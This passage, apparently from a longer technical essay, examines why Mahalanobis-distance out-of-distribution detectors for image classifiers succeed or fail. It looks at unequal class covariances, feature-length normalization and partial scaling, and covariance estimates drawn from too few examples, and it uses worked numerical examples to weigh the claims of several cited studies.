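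The number of extra OOD inputs accepted depends on where they fall. The detector accepts two intervals with a total length of 19.7 units. Cutting each class off at 1.96 of its own standard deviations would also accept 95% of familiar inputs, but the intervals would total only 15.7 units. If OOD inputs are spread evenly along the line, the shared variance lets in about 26% more of them. If they all fall near the wide class, it lets in fewer than the separate cutoffs would, because it cuts that class off too close to its mean.

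The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of classes. The overall rate rises from 5% to 9% if the wide class grows from half of the familiar inputs to 90%, and falls to 1% if the tight class grows to 90% instead. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) showed this effect with a different score, the largest class score before softmax, in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. On a CIFAR-10 network, a single threshold gave very different false-alarm rates for different classes, and changing the class mix shifted the overall rate by about a percentage point. They proposed a separate threshold for each predicted class. Separate thresholds would fix the problem completely in the one-dimensional example. With more features, they can correct for a class that is too wide or too tight overall, but not for one stretched in a different direction from the rest.

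Much smaller differences in variance have the same effect on false alarms when there are many features. Suppose the variances are 0.9 and 1.1 in each of 1,024 independent directions, so that the shared variance is 1. The squared distances to the true mean then average 922 for the tight class and 1,126 for the wide one, with standard deviations of about 41 and 50. The 95% threshold is about 1,191, more than six standard deviations above the tight class's average, so again nearly every false alarm comes from the wide class. The threshold would be about 1,100 if both variances were 1, so the mismatch raises it only modestly and does little to reduce detection of OOD inputs, even though it makes false alarms very uneven.

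### Early plots from small networks

Researchers questioned the shared covariance soon after Lee and colleagues proposed the detector. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to tell MNIST's handwritten zeros from ones. They plotted the network's two class scores for each image, and the two clusters clearly had different covariances.

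Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found the same in penultimate features rather than class scores. They trained a network on four of the digits, with only three features in the penultimate layer so that they could plot them. One class spread mainly along a single axis and the others did not. Kamoi and Kobayashi made a similar plot with two features and overlaid the detector's contours, which fitted the classes badly.

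Kamoi and Kobayashi also offered a reason why the covariances differ. Lengthening a feature vector multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, apart from the biases, so their order doesn't change. Each class can therefore stretch outwards from the origin along its own direction. Suppose one class has its mean at (10, 0), with variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and another has its mean at (0, 10), with variances 1 and 9. Pooling them gives a variance of 5 along both axes, so the shared covariance describes a circle even though both classes are ellipses.

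These plots are weak evidence about large networks, because in a layer with only two or three features, all the variation has to lie in directions that also separate the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi argued that the misfit matters less in high-dimensional feature spaces, where the detector can rely on low-variance directions.

Ndiour and colleagues also tried to link the misfit to poor detection. At one inner layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the shared-covariance detector had an AUROC of 86.4% on SVHN, against 93.4% for softmax confidence. They attributed such failures to the shared covariance, which they expected to fit worse further inside the network. But the same detector reached 94.6% at a layer still further inside. Reducing the number of dimensions and then giving each class its own covariance raised the 86.4% only to 88.8%, so unequal covariances can explain at most a small part of that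 failure.

Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *FeCAM* that differences between classes also depend on what the network has learned. They trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and computed features for all 100. The unseen classes were more widely spread than the training classes, and their spread was more uneven across directions. A shared covariance is therefore likely to suit new classes less well when the detector is fitted to them on a frozen network.

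The shared covariance remains in use, partly because pooling the classes provides far more examples for the estimate. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) still uses one covariance for all classes. Its theoretical argument relies on neural collapse, the tendency of features to shrink towards their class means late in training. This shrinkage alone does not remove the differences between class covariances that affect the detector. If every class shrinks by the same factor, the shared covariance does too, and whitening cancels the change.

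### Measuring the mismatch

Müller and Hein measured the mismatch on large ImageNet networks. Let $\hat\Sigma_i$ be the covariance of class $i$ alone, and define

$$A_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\bigl(\hat\Sigma_i-\hat\Sigma\bigr)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Whitening turns the shared covariance into the identity matrix, so $A_i$ is the whitened class covariance minus the identity. For a vector $u$ of length 1, $u^{\top}A_iu$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance in that direction of the whitened space. A value of 0.5 means that the class varies 50% more than the shared covariance predicts, and −1 means that it does not vary at all. Müller and Hein square this difference, so that excesses and deficits cannot cancel, and average it over all directions:

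$$\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[(u^{\top}A_iu)^2\bigr] = \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_i^2)+\operatorname{tr}(A_i)^2}{d(d+2)} .$$

The formula can be derived in coordinates along the principal directions of $A_i$. If $a_1,\dots,a_d$ are the eigenvalues of $A_i$, then $u^{\top}A_iu=\sum_k a_k u_k^2$ in these coordinates. For a random direction $u$, $u_k^4$ has mean $3/(d(d+2))$ and $u_j^2u_k^2$ has mean $1/(d(d+2))$ when $j\neq k$. Squaring the sum and substituting these means gives the formula. The reported score is the average over all classes, and lower is better.

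The two stretched classes each have variances 9 and 1 where the shared variance is 5, so $A$ has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.8. Its trace is 0, the trace of $A^2$ is 1.28, and the measure is $2.56/8 = 0.32$. If instead one class has variance 9 in both directions and the other has variance 1 in both, the eigenvalues for the wide class are 0.8 and 0.8, and the trace is 1.6. The measure is then $(2.56+2.56)/8 = 0.64$, twice its previous value, although the deviations along the two axes are the same size as before.

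This is because the measure responds differently to size and shape. If $\bar a$ is the mean of the eigenvalues and $v$ their variance, it equals

$$\bar a^2 + \frac{2v}{d+2}.$$

The first term reflects how much wider or tighter the class is overall. It is also the term that shifts the class's scores, because the average squared distance of its training members to their mean is $d(1+\bar a)$. The second term reflects differences in shape, and it shrinks as features are added. With 1,024 features, half of the eigenvalues at 0.8 and half at −0.8, the measure is only about 0.001, although the class's variance differs from the shared estimate by 80% along every principal direction. With all the eigenvalues at 0.8, the measure is 0.64. Classes can therefore have different shapes even when the measure is low.

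### The values for ImageNet networks

Before normalization, Müller and Hein's scores range from 0.05 to 0.26. The table lists some of them with the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95, averaged over the five OOD sets.

| Network | Deviation score | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 41.6% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 39.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.23 | 25.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-1K only | 0.22 | 46.3% |
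| EVA02-B (a vision transformer) | 0.21 | 25.5% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg2 | 0.14 | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 augreg | 0.05 | 25.7% |

The square root of the score gives a typical relative difference in variance, which is about 51% for the SwinV2-B and 22% for the augreg network. The augreg network, whose norms and tails were closest to the Gaussian model, again fits best. Normalizing the features lowers the score of every other network Müller and Hein measured.

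Across networks, though, the deviation score barely predicts detection performance. Its correlation with FPR95 is only about 0.1 over the eleven networks in Müller and Hein's comparison. The two ConvNeXtV2-B networks have almost the same score, but FPR95 is 21 points lower for the one with extra pretraining. Augreg2 has a lower score and worse detection than both. Janiak and colleagues predicted detection better from how fast the eigenvalues of the shared covariance fall and how many directions the features spread into around a typical point, neither of which compares one class with another.

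Sampling noise explains little of these scores. Each class covariance is estimated from a limited number of images, so it would differ from the shared one even if the true covariances were identical. Goswami and colleagues give 1,300 training images per class for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the full dataset has about as many per class. If the features are Gaussian with the shared covariance, a class's estimated variance along any direction in the whitened space is the average of $n$ squared standard Gaussian variables, where $n$ is the number of images in the class. This average has mean 1 and variance $2/n$, so noise alone would produce a score of about $2/1300$, or 0.0015, which is a small fraction of even the augreg network's 0.05.

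Heavy tails increase the noise because a few extreme images can dominate a class's variance. The noise is approximately $(\kappa-1)/n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis. For the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, $\kappa$ is 9 and the noise contributes about 0.006. Noise alone would produce 0.26 only if the kurtosis were about 340, so the differences between classes on the SwinV2-B are almost certainly real. The noise is this small only because the measure averages over all directions, and the most extreme directions of a single class's covariance are much less reliable.

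Müller and Hein also examined three directions: a random one, one with large variance and one with small variance. In each, they divided the 1,000 class variances by the shared variance and plotted the ratios. Except on the augreg network, the ratios clustered more tightly around 1 after normalization in all three directions, so the mismatch also exists outside the dominant directions of the features.

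### Which familiar images the detector rejects

If some classes are more spread out than the shared covariance implies, they should produce more than their share of false alarms, as in the two-class example. Müller and Hein checked this by counting how many classes the false alarms came from. At the usual threshold, the familiar test images that the detector rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

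Müller and Hein compare this with an ideal in which the rejected images come evenly from all 1,000 classes, but chance alone would leave some classes out. If each class has 50 test images and each image has a 5% chance of rejection, the probability that a class has no rejected images is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%. About 923 classes would then have at least one. If half of the classes instead had a 10% rejection rate and the rest had none, the expected number would be about 497. The observed number, 634, is closer to this uneven case.

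Differences in variance are a likely cause of the extra rejections, given the deviation scores, but the count alone cannot rule out other causes. A class with many unusual or mislabelled photographs would have more rejections even if the detector used exactly the right covariance for it, and so would a class with heavier tails than the others.

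## Partial scaling and the reason normalization helps

Length normalization divides each feature vector by its norm, so that it has length 1. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis detector fitted and applied to these normalized vectors. It lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% on the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested. They attribute the improvement to normalized features being closer to the Gaussian model. Janiak and colleagues found that full normalization is often not the best setting, and their results can be used to test Müller and Hein's explanation.

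### Adjusting lengths by degrees

Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by a power of its own norm:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}, \qquad \lVert \phi_\beta(z)\rVert = \lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}.$$

The direction of the vector stays the same. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector alone, and $\beta = 1$ is length normalization. Here is the effect on two vectors with norms 10 and 40:

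| β | Norm 10 becomes | Norm 40 becomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Only the ratio affects the detector's scores, because the class means and the covariance are refitted after scaling. If every vector doubles in length, every deviation doubles and the covariance quadruples, so the Mahalanobis distances stay the same.

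When $\beta$ is above 1, the order of the lengths reverses. Under Janiak and colleagues' formula, a vector with norm 40 ends up inside the unit sphere and shorter than one that started at 10, although they describe such values as contracting long vectors towards the sphere. At $\beta = 2$, the lengths differ by the same factor as they did originally, but in the opposite order.

This reversal could be useful because, on many networks, longer vectors tend to get larger Mahalanobis scores. Values of $\beta$ below 1 keep some of that increase for vectors that were originally long, while values above 1 raise the scores of originally short vectors instead. Setting $\beta$ above 1 should therefore make it easier to detect plain black images, which often have short feature vectors, and setting it below 1 should help with OOD images whose vectors are unusually long.

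The map also changes how much length counts compared with direction. Before scaling, making a vector 10% longer moves it as far as turning it by 0.1 radians. After scaling, a small change in length moves it $|1-\beta|$ times as far as the matching turn does, so length counts half as much at $\beta = 0.5$ and not at all at $\beta = 1$.

### Choosing β without OOD images

Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ using two properties of the in-distribution features, which they compute for each value of $\beta$ on a grid from −2 to 2. Tuning $\beta$ on OOD images would assume that we know in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

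One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, an estimate of how many independent directions the data fill around a typical point. For a feature vector whose nearest neighbours lie at distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$, with $k = 50$, the estimate is

$$m = -\Bigl[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Bigr]^{-1},$$

and they average it over the dataset. If points lie evenly along a line, the number of neighbours grows in proportion to distance, so $r_j/r_k$ is about $j/k$. The average logarithm is then about −1, and $m$ is about 1. On a flat sheet the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so $r_j/r_k$ is about $\sqrt{j/k}$ and $m$ is about 2.

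The other is the slope $s$ of the within-class eigenvalue spectrum. This is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues against their rank, from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before it. The variance then falls by a factor of about 2,100 over 768 directions.

The rule multiplies the two, $P(\beta) = m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|$, and selects a turning point of the product. It averages $P$ at the two ends of the grid, then picks the $\beta$ in between whose $P$ is farthest from that average. Suppose $P$ is 0.08 at $\beta = -2$, rises to 0.12 at $\beta = 0.75$ and falls to 0.09 at $\beta = 2$. The end average is 0.085, and the rule picks $\beta = 0.75$. If the curve dips in the middle instead, the rule picks the bottom of the dip. When there is no clear turning point, it takes the $\beta$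 with the largest $P$.

The justification for this rule is rather thin. Janiak and colleagues chose the product because it tracks detection across networks. Their conference slides give a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude, with lower products going with lower FPR95. This pattern suggests choosing the $\beta$ with the smallest product, but the rule picks the curve's turning point, which is usually a maximum because the curve rises in the middle for most networks. They correctly point out that a pattern across networks need not hold within one network as $\beta$ changes, but then the pattern gives no reason to prefer the turning point either, and the rule has to be justified by its results.

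### How much the choice of β gains

Janiak and colleagues report these values of FPR95, averaged over 12 vision transformers and the five OOD sets:

| Detector | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

Choosing $\beta$ improves on full normalization by 0.7 points on average for the ordinary detector, and most of that gain comes from two augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, one base-size and one large. Full normalization raised their FPR95 by about three points each, from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%. For these two networks, the chosen $\beta$ performs almost exactly like no scaling, which avoids the increase. On the other ten networks, the average gain over full normalization was about 0.2 points. In a longer list of 21 networks, the chosen $\beta$ beat full normalization on 13, tied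 on two and lost on six. The rule therefore seems most useful for the few networks that normalization harms.

They also searched for the best $\beta$ directly, using the OOD images, in steps of 0.25. The best value varied widely with both the network and the OOD set. Moderate positive values often worked well, but in some cases the best value was negative or well above 1. This spread probably overstates how much the choice of $\beta$ matters, because where FPR95 hardly changes with $\beta$, small chance differences determine which value scores best.

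Full normalization gained only 1.2 points here, compared with 7.6 in the 44-network study. The choice of networks explains part of the difference. Müller and Hein's set includes four SwinV2 networks, which gained between 8 and 17 points, and a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. That ResNet-50 alone adds more than a point to the average. The 12-network set has no comparable networks, and two of its networks got worse with normalization.

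The networks are only part of the explanation. Both studies include a base-size CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K and then ImageNet-1K. Its FPR95 after normalization is almost the same in both, at 28.1% and 27.8%, but without scaling it is 43.2% for Müller and Hein and 33.5% for Janiak and colleagues. The two set-ups must differ in some way that mainly affects unscaled features. The studies may have prepared the images differently, since the base-size augreg ViT has a classification accuracy of 84.5% in one and 78.5% in the other. It is therefore safer to compare results within each study than between them.

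Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, independently used the same map, with exponents from 0 to 1, in detectors that rely on class scores. An exponent near 1 worked best on CIFAR-10, but about 0.2 was better on ImageNet, and full normalization substantially hurt detection on a 200-class version of ImageNet. They conclude that length carries useful information on more varied datasets. Their exponents don't transfer to the Mahalanobis detector, however, because their detectors depend on absolute length. The classifier's last layer keeps its original weights, so shortening a feature vector also shrinks its class scores and flattens the softmax. They too found it hard to choose the exponent without OOD data. Their method for choosing it, which hides the score of the correct class to imitate an unknown input, gave an average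 AUROC of 86.24%, compared with 87.20% for exponents set by hand.

### Size and stretch

To explain why scaling affects detection, Janiak and colleagues split the Mahalanobis score into two factors. Let $\delta$ be the deviation of the scaled feature vector from the nearest class mean, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the scaled features along the $i$-th principal direction. Then

$$S = \delta^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \lVert\delta\rVert^2\,W, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

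where $p_i$ is the share of the deviation's squared length that lies along direction $i$. The squared length is the size of the deviation. $W$ is the stretch, which depends only on the deviation's direction and is large when the deviation points along directions where the training data hardly vary.

In the two-feature example from the first section, the point (4, 4) has a squared length of 32 and lies along the direction with variance 9, so its stretch is 1/9 and its score is 3.56. The point (2, −2) has a squared length of only 8, but it lies along the direction with variance 1, so its stretch is 1 and its score is 8.

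Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance over in-distribution inputs splits exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log S) = \operatorname{Var}(\log\lVert\delta\rVert^2) + \operatorname{Var}(\log W) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\log\lVert\delta\rVert^2, \log W).$$

Janiak and colleagues call the left-hand side the instability of the score. When it is large, scores vary widely among familiar images, so the threshold must be high to accept 95% of them. They found that the covariance is usually negative, meaning that large deviations tend to have small stretch. This makes sense if the largest deviations tend to point along high-variance directions. A negative covariance lowers the instability. If the two variances are 0.20 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.12, the instability is 0.11, less than either variance alone.

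Changing $\beta$ affects both factors because it rescales whole feature vectors measured from the origin, which moves the class means, turns the deviations and changes the covariance. Simply lengthening or shortening the deviations would leave their stretch unchanged. As $\beta$ increased, instability rose on an augreg ViT but fell on a CLIP network and on BEiTv2, another vision transformer. This fits the detection results reasonably well, since full normalization improved detection with the BEiTv2 and CLIP networks in the paper's tests and harmed it with two of the four augreg ViTs.

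### Testing the Gaussian explanation

Müller and Hein's explanation can be written as an argument:

- On the networks where the detector fails, the features do not fit the Gaussian model.
- The misfit causes the failure.
- Normalization reduces the misfit.
- Therefore, normalization improves detection.

The features of some failing networks, such as SwinV2-B and augreg2, clearly do not fit the assumptions of Mahalanobis detection. But among the networks that Müller and Hein measured, those with good detection often fit badly too, so the deviation score of the class covariances barely predicts FPR95. Finding a poor fit in a failing network therefore doesn't tell us much about why it fails.

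There is less evidence that misfit causes the failure. In the rescaling experiment on the SwinV2-B, changing the lengths of the OOD feature vectors was enough to move FPR95 to 0% or 100%, which shows that length strongly affects the score. The experiment does not test the effect of misfit, because only the OOD vectors changed. The means, the covariance and the threshold stayed the same, so the Gaussian model fitted equally badly in both cases.

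Augreg and augreg2 provide a better test, since they differ only in fine-tuning. Augreg2 has the worse fit, and its FPR95 is 28.5 points higher. If misfit explained the difference, removing it should close most of the gap. Normalization lowers augreg2's deviation score to 0.07, close to augreg's 0.05, but lowers its FPR95 only to 38.2%, which closes 16 of the 28.5 points. The remaining 12.5 points must come from something else, or from a kind of misfit that the deviation score doesn't measure.

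Normalization generally reduces the misfit. Müller and Hein's Q-Q plots move closer to the Gaussian line, and the deviation score falls on every network except augreg. The normalized features still can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all lie on a sphere and so have the same norm, while the norm of any Gaussian vector with some spread varies.

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have nearly Gaussian coordinates. In 1,024 dimensions, each coordinate has a kurtosis of 2.994, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. On a circle, the kurtosis is 1.5 and the coordinates pile up near the two extremes. Real features are somewhere in between, because a class may vary mainly in a few directions even when the feature space has a thousand. Normalization can therefore bring features close to a Gaussian, but how close depends on how many directions they vary in.

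If better fit were the main reason for better detection, the networks whose fit improved most should also improve most at detection. In a rough check on 11 networks using Müller and Hein's figures, the correlation between the fall in deviation score and the fall in FPR95 is about 0.5, but it drops to about 0.14 without the augreg network, which improved on neither measure. The largest fall in FPR95, from 47.1% to 30.4%, was in a ViT-B/16 whose deviation score fell only from 0.12 to 0.09. These figures offer little support for the link between fit and detection, but the sample is small and the deviation score captures only differences between class covariances. A measure of tail weight might track detection more closely.

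Normalization improves detection on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are the base-size and large augreg ViTs, where the Gaussian explanation correctly predicts little gain. It doesn't predict worse detection, yet FPR95 rose by 2.6 and 2.9 points in Müller and Hein's tests and by 3.0 and 2.9 in those of Janiak and colleagues. Presumably, feature length carried some useful information on these networks, and normalization removed it.

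The remaining exception is a ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. This average hides two opposite changes, and Müller and Hein's results for two larger ResNets follow a similar pattern:

| Network | Near-OOD, unscaled | Near-OOD, normalized | Far-OOD, unscaled | Far-OOD, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 58.7% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
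| ResNet-152 | 71.3% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The ResNet-50's AUROC also improved, from 86.5% to 87.5%. Normalization made near-OOD images easier to detect on this network and far-OOD images harder. A better description of the training data doesn't obviously explain these opposite effects. Perhaps many far-OOD images had feature vectors of unusual length on these networks, which made them easier to detect before normalization.

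The results for partial scaling raise a similar problem for the Gaussian explanation. Janiak and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ varies with the OOD set. The Gaussian fit depends only on the training data, so if fit were all that mattered, each network would have one best $\beta$ for every OOD set. Some of this variation is noise, but if the rest is real, the properties of the OOD images must also matter. A best $\beta$ other than 1 doesn't refute the Gaussian explanation by itself, because the fit might also be best at a value other than 1.

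Normalization also helps a detector that doesn't assume Gaussian features. A normalizing flow learns to transform a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, into a more complicated one, so it can fit feature distributions of many shapes. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that fitting a flow to length-normalized features substantially improved far-OOD detection. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary picture of a cat can have an unusually large feature norm, and a density model then assigns it a low likelihood. Flows can also struggle with heavy tails, so part of the improvement may still come from a better fit. But the result suggests that normalization does more than make features suitable for a Gaussian.

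The evidence supports a weaker account than Müller and Hein's. On many networks, the feature vectors of familiar images vary in length for reasons largely unrelated to whether the images are familiar. Normalization removes this harmful variation, whether or not the resulting features are Gaussian. On some networks, length also helps identify OOD inputs, so normalization removes useful information too.

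### The geometric explanation

Janiak and colleagues offer an alternative explanation that does not depend on Gaussian features. In their view, detection is reliable when the scores of familiar images are stable, and stability depends on how many directions the features fill locally and how unevenly their variance is spread. An uneven spectrum makes the stretch factor more sensitive to a deviation's direction. Scaling changes this geometry, so the best $\beta$ can differ between networks and need not be 1.

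This explanation fits the augreg ViTs better than the Gaussian one does, since it allows normalization to make scores less stable, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. The 0.85 correlation comes from comparing publicly available vision transformers, many of which share an architecture or pretraining data, so they are not independent cases. Janiak and colleagues also examined more than a dozen measures of geometry, several of them on three different matrices, before settling on the product of two. With that many candidates, some combination was likely to correlate well by chance. A convincing test would use networks that were not used to choose the measure.

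Their intuition for the product also doesn't fit the result well. They describe a steep spectrum as a sign of compact classes and argue that features with a low local dimension need very compact classes. This suggests that a steeper slope should improve detection when the local dimension is fixed. But in their data, detection is better when the product is lower, which favours a flatter slope.

Within a single network, the link is even weaker. Janiak and colleagues tried to predict how instability changes with $\beta$ from the local dimension, the slope and the curvature of the spectrum, fitting three coefficients separately for each network. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual instability was only 0.54, and it varied widely between networks. On one ViT in their slides, the product stays near 0.09 over the whole range of $\beta$, while FPR95 on NINCO ranges from roughly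 65% to 85%.

Some of the experiments were interventions. One rotated the deviations, which left their size unchanged but altered the variance of the stretch factor. These interventions confirm what the algebra already implies about the two factors, but they do not show that changing the stretch changes detection. Instability also describes only familiar images, so it cannot explain why the best $\beta$ depends on the OOD set.

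Kim and Yoon accept the Gaussian explanation of normalization, but their detector relies on a different geometric property. They found that, with normalized features, a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while an OOD image is not clearly closest to any one of them. Adding the variance of these distances across classes improved on Mahalanobis++. Their theory assumes that the class means are equally far from one another, which for ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires at least 999 features. A ViT-B has 768, so the theory does not strictly apply to many of the networks discussed here.

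The Gaussian and geometric explanations overlap because heavy tails are one cause of unstable scores. With 1,024 Gaussian features and a correct covariance, the instability of the distance to the true class mean is only about 0.002, so scores typically vary by about 4%. For the heavy-tailed t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, it is about 0.49, and scores typically vary by a factor of two. Reducing heavy tails is therefore one way to stabilize the scores, but stable scores don't require a Gaussian. If every familiar image lay at the same whitened distance from its class mean, the instability would be zero, whatever the distribution of directions.

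An experiment could separate the two explanations by measuring tail weight, the deviation score, instability and FPR95 at every value of $\beta$ on the same networks. Müller and Hein measured the Gaussian fit only at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, and Janiak and colleagues varied $\beta$ without measuring the fit. Neither study therefore shows whether detection is best where the features are closest to Gaussian or where the scores are most stable.

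## Covariance estimated from too few examples

The Mahalanobis detector can fail even when the Gaussian model is a good one, because the training set is too small to estimate the covariance matrix accurately. More training data fixes this problem. It would not fix the failures described so far, because heavy-tailed classes would stay heavy-tailed and classes with different covariances would stay different.

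Estimation error is negligible in the ImageNet experiments because 1.2 million images are plenty to estimate the 524,800 distinct entries in the shared covariance of 1,024 features. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would all lie between about 0.94 and 1.06. The error would be much larger for a company launching a chatbot with only five example sentences for each kind of request.

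### Singular matrices and the pseudoinverse

Suppose the training set has 60 sentences, five in each of 12 classes, and the network computes 768 features. The five deviations from a class mean add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. Each class contributes at most four independent directions, for a total of at most 48. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the other 720 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Measuring deviations from one overall mean raises the limit to 59, but some of those directions then describe differences between classes instead of variation within them.

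The rank of the shared covariance is at most $N - C$, the number of examples minus the number of classes. With 12 classes and 768 features, the matrix can be invertible only if there are at least 65 examples per class. A separate matrix for each class would need at least 769 examples in every class, which Ahuja and colleagues give as a reason to share a covariance. Their condition for avoiding rank deficiency, more examples than features, is slightly too weak. For example, 150 classes of six examples each give 900 examples for 768 features, but the rank is at most 750.

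A large training set does not guarantee a usable inverse either, because some features may be zero for every training image and others may be almost exact combinations of one another. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) fitted Gaussians to the features of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on four text datasets. The smallest eigenvalues were around $10^{-12}$, so the inverse gives those directions weights of around $10^{12}$, and rounding errors can distort the result.

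The usual workaround for a singular matrix is the pseudoinverse. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros at zero:

$$D_c^{+}(x) = \sum_{i:\,\lambda_i>0}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

As before, $y_i$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along direction $i$. The sum leaves out every direction in which the training examples did not vary. With 60 sentences, an input could differ greatly from a class mean in any of those 720 directions and still have a distance of zero.

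The distances of the training examples also cannot distinguish typical sentences from odd ones. In this example, the squared distance of every training sentence to its own class mean is exactly 48, whatever the sentences are, provided that the rank reaches its limit. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the deviations from the class means, then $\hat\Sigma = Z^{\top}Z/60$, and the squared distances are 60 times the diagonal entries of $Z(Z^{\top}Z)^{+}Z^{\top}$. This matrix projects onto the vectors whose entries sum to zero within each class, so its diagonal entries are all $1-\tfrac15$, and each squared distance is $60 \cdot \tfrac45 = 48$.

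New sentences score quite differently from training sentences. If the true features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the average squared distance of a new familiar sentence to its class mean is only about 5. A threshold based on the training scores would therefore accept almost anything. Engineers need separate familiar examples to set the threshold, but they lack these when data are scarce.

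### Noise in a full-rank estimate

Even an invertible estimate may be poor. Suppose the true covariance is the identity matrix and there are twice as many examples as features. A classical result, the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the range of the estimated eigenvalues when both numbers are large:

$$\Bigl(1-\sqrt{d/n}\Bigr)^2 \;\le\; \lambda_i \;\le\; \Bigl(1+\sqrt{d/n}\Bigr)^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples minus the number of estimated means. With $n = 2d$, the estimated variances run from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true value is 1. Inverting them magnifies the errors in the smallest estimates. The resulting weights should all be 1, but they run from 0.34 to 11.7, and the largest go to directions whose variance happened to be small in this sample.

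We can calculate how much this weakens the detector. With $\gamma = d/n$, the average weight is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the average squared weight is $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. Suppose there are 1,024 features and an OOD input whose mean is displaced from the class mean by a squared distance of 150, in a random direction. With the true covariance, familiar inputs score 1,024 on average with a standard deviation of 45, and the OOD input scores 150 higher on average, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations. With a covariance estimated from $n = 2{,}048$ examples, familiar inputs score about 2,048 on average with a standard deviation of 128, and the gap is 300, or 2.3 standard deviations.

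In general, noise multiplies the gap by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. This factor is 0.95 with ten examples per feature, 0.71 with two, and 0.30 with 1.1 examples per feature. The factor is the same for any invertible true covariance, because changing coordinates to make the true covariance the identity leaves all the distances unchanged.

The calculation also shows why thresholds taken from the chi-square distribution fail. Training examples have an average squared distance of exactly $d$ to their class means, but new familiar inputs average $d/(1-\gamma)$. When $n = 2d$, this average is twice as large, and a detector with such a threshold will reject nearly all new familiar inputs.

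Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, had this problem when detecting manufacturing defects. They used the MVTec AD benchmark, which has 15 categories of objects and textures and only defect-free photographs for training. They took features from an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet and fitted one Gaussian to each category. In one test, a chi-square threshold that should have rejected 0.3% of defect-free images rejected 99.8%. Adding altered copies of the photographs to the training set lowered this to 13.5% for the smallest EfficientNet and 44.7% for a larger one. The covariance may still have been badly estimated, because altered copies carry less information than new photographs. A poor Gaussian fit could also explain some of the remaining false alarms.

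### Shrinkage and the diagonal estimator

Shrinkage averages the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that has no small eigenvalues. The usual choice is the identity, scaled to have the same total variance as the estimate:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar\lambda\, I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}.$$

The intensity $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ moves towards the average $\bar\lambda$, becoming $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i+\alpha\bar\lambda$. At $\alpha = 1$, the detector uses ordinary Euclidean distance, up to a constant factor.

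Suppose the estimated covariance matrix of four features has eigenvalues 4, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.25, so shrinkage with an intensity of 0.1 multiplies each eigenvalue by 0.9 and adds 0.125.

| Estimated eigenvalue | After shrinkage | Weight with pseudoinverse | Weight with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.725 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.025 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 8 |

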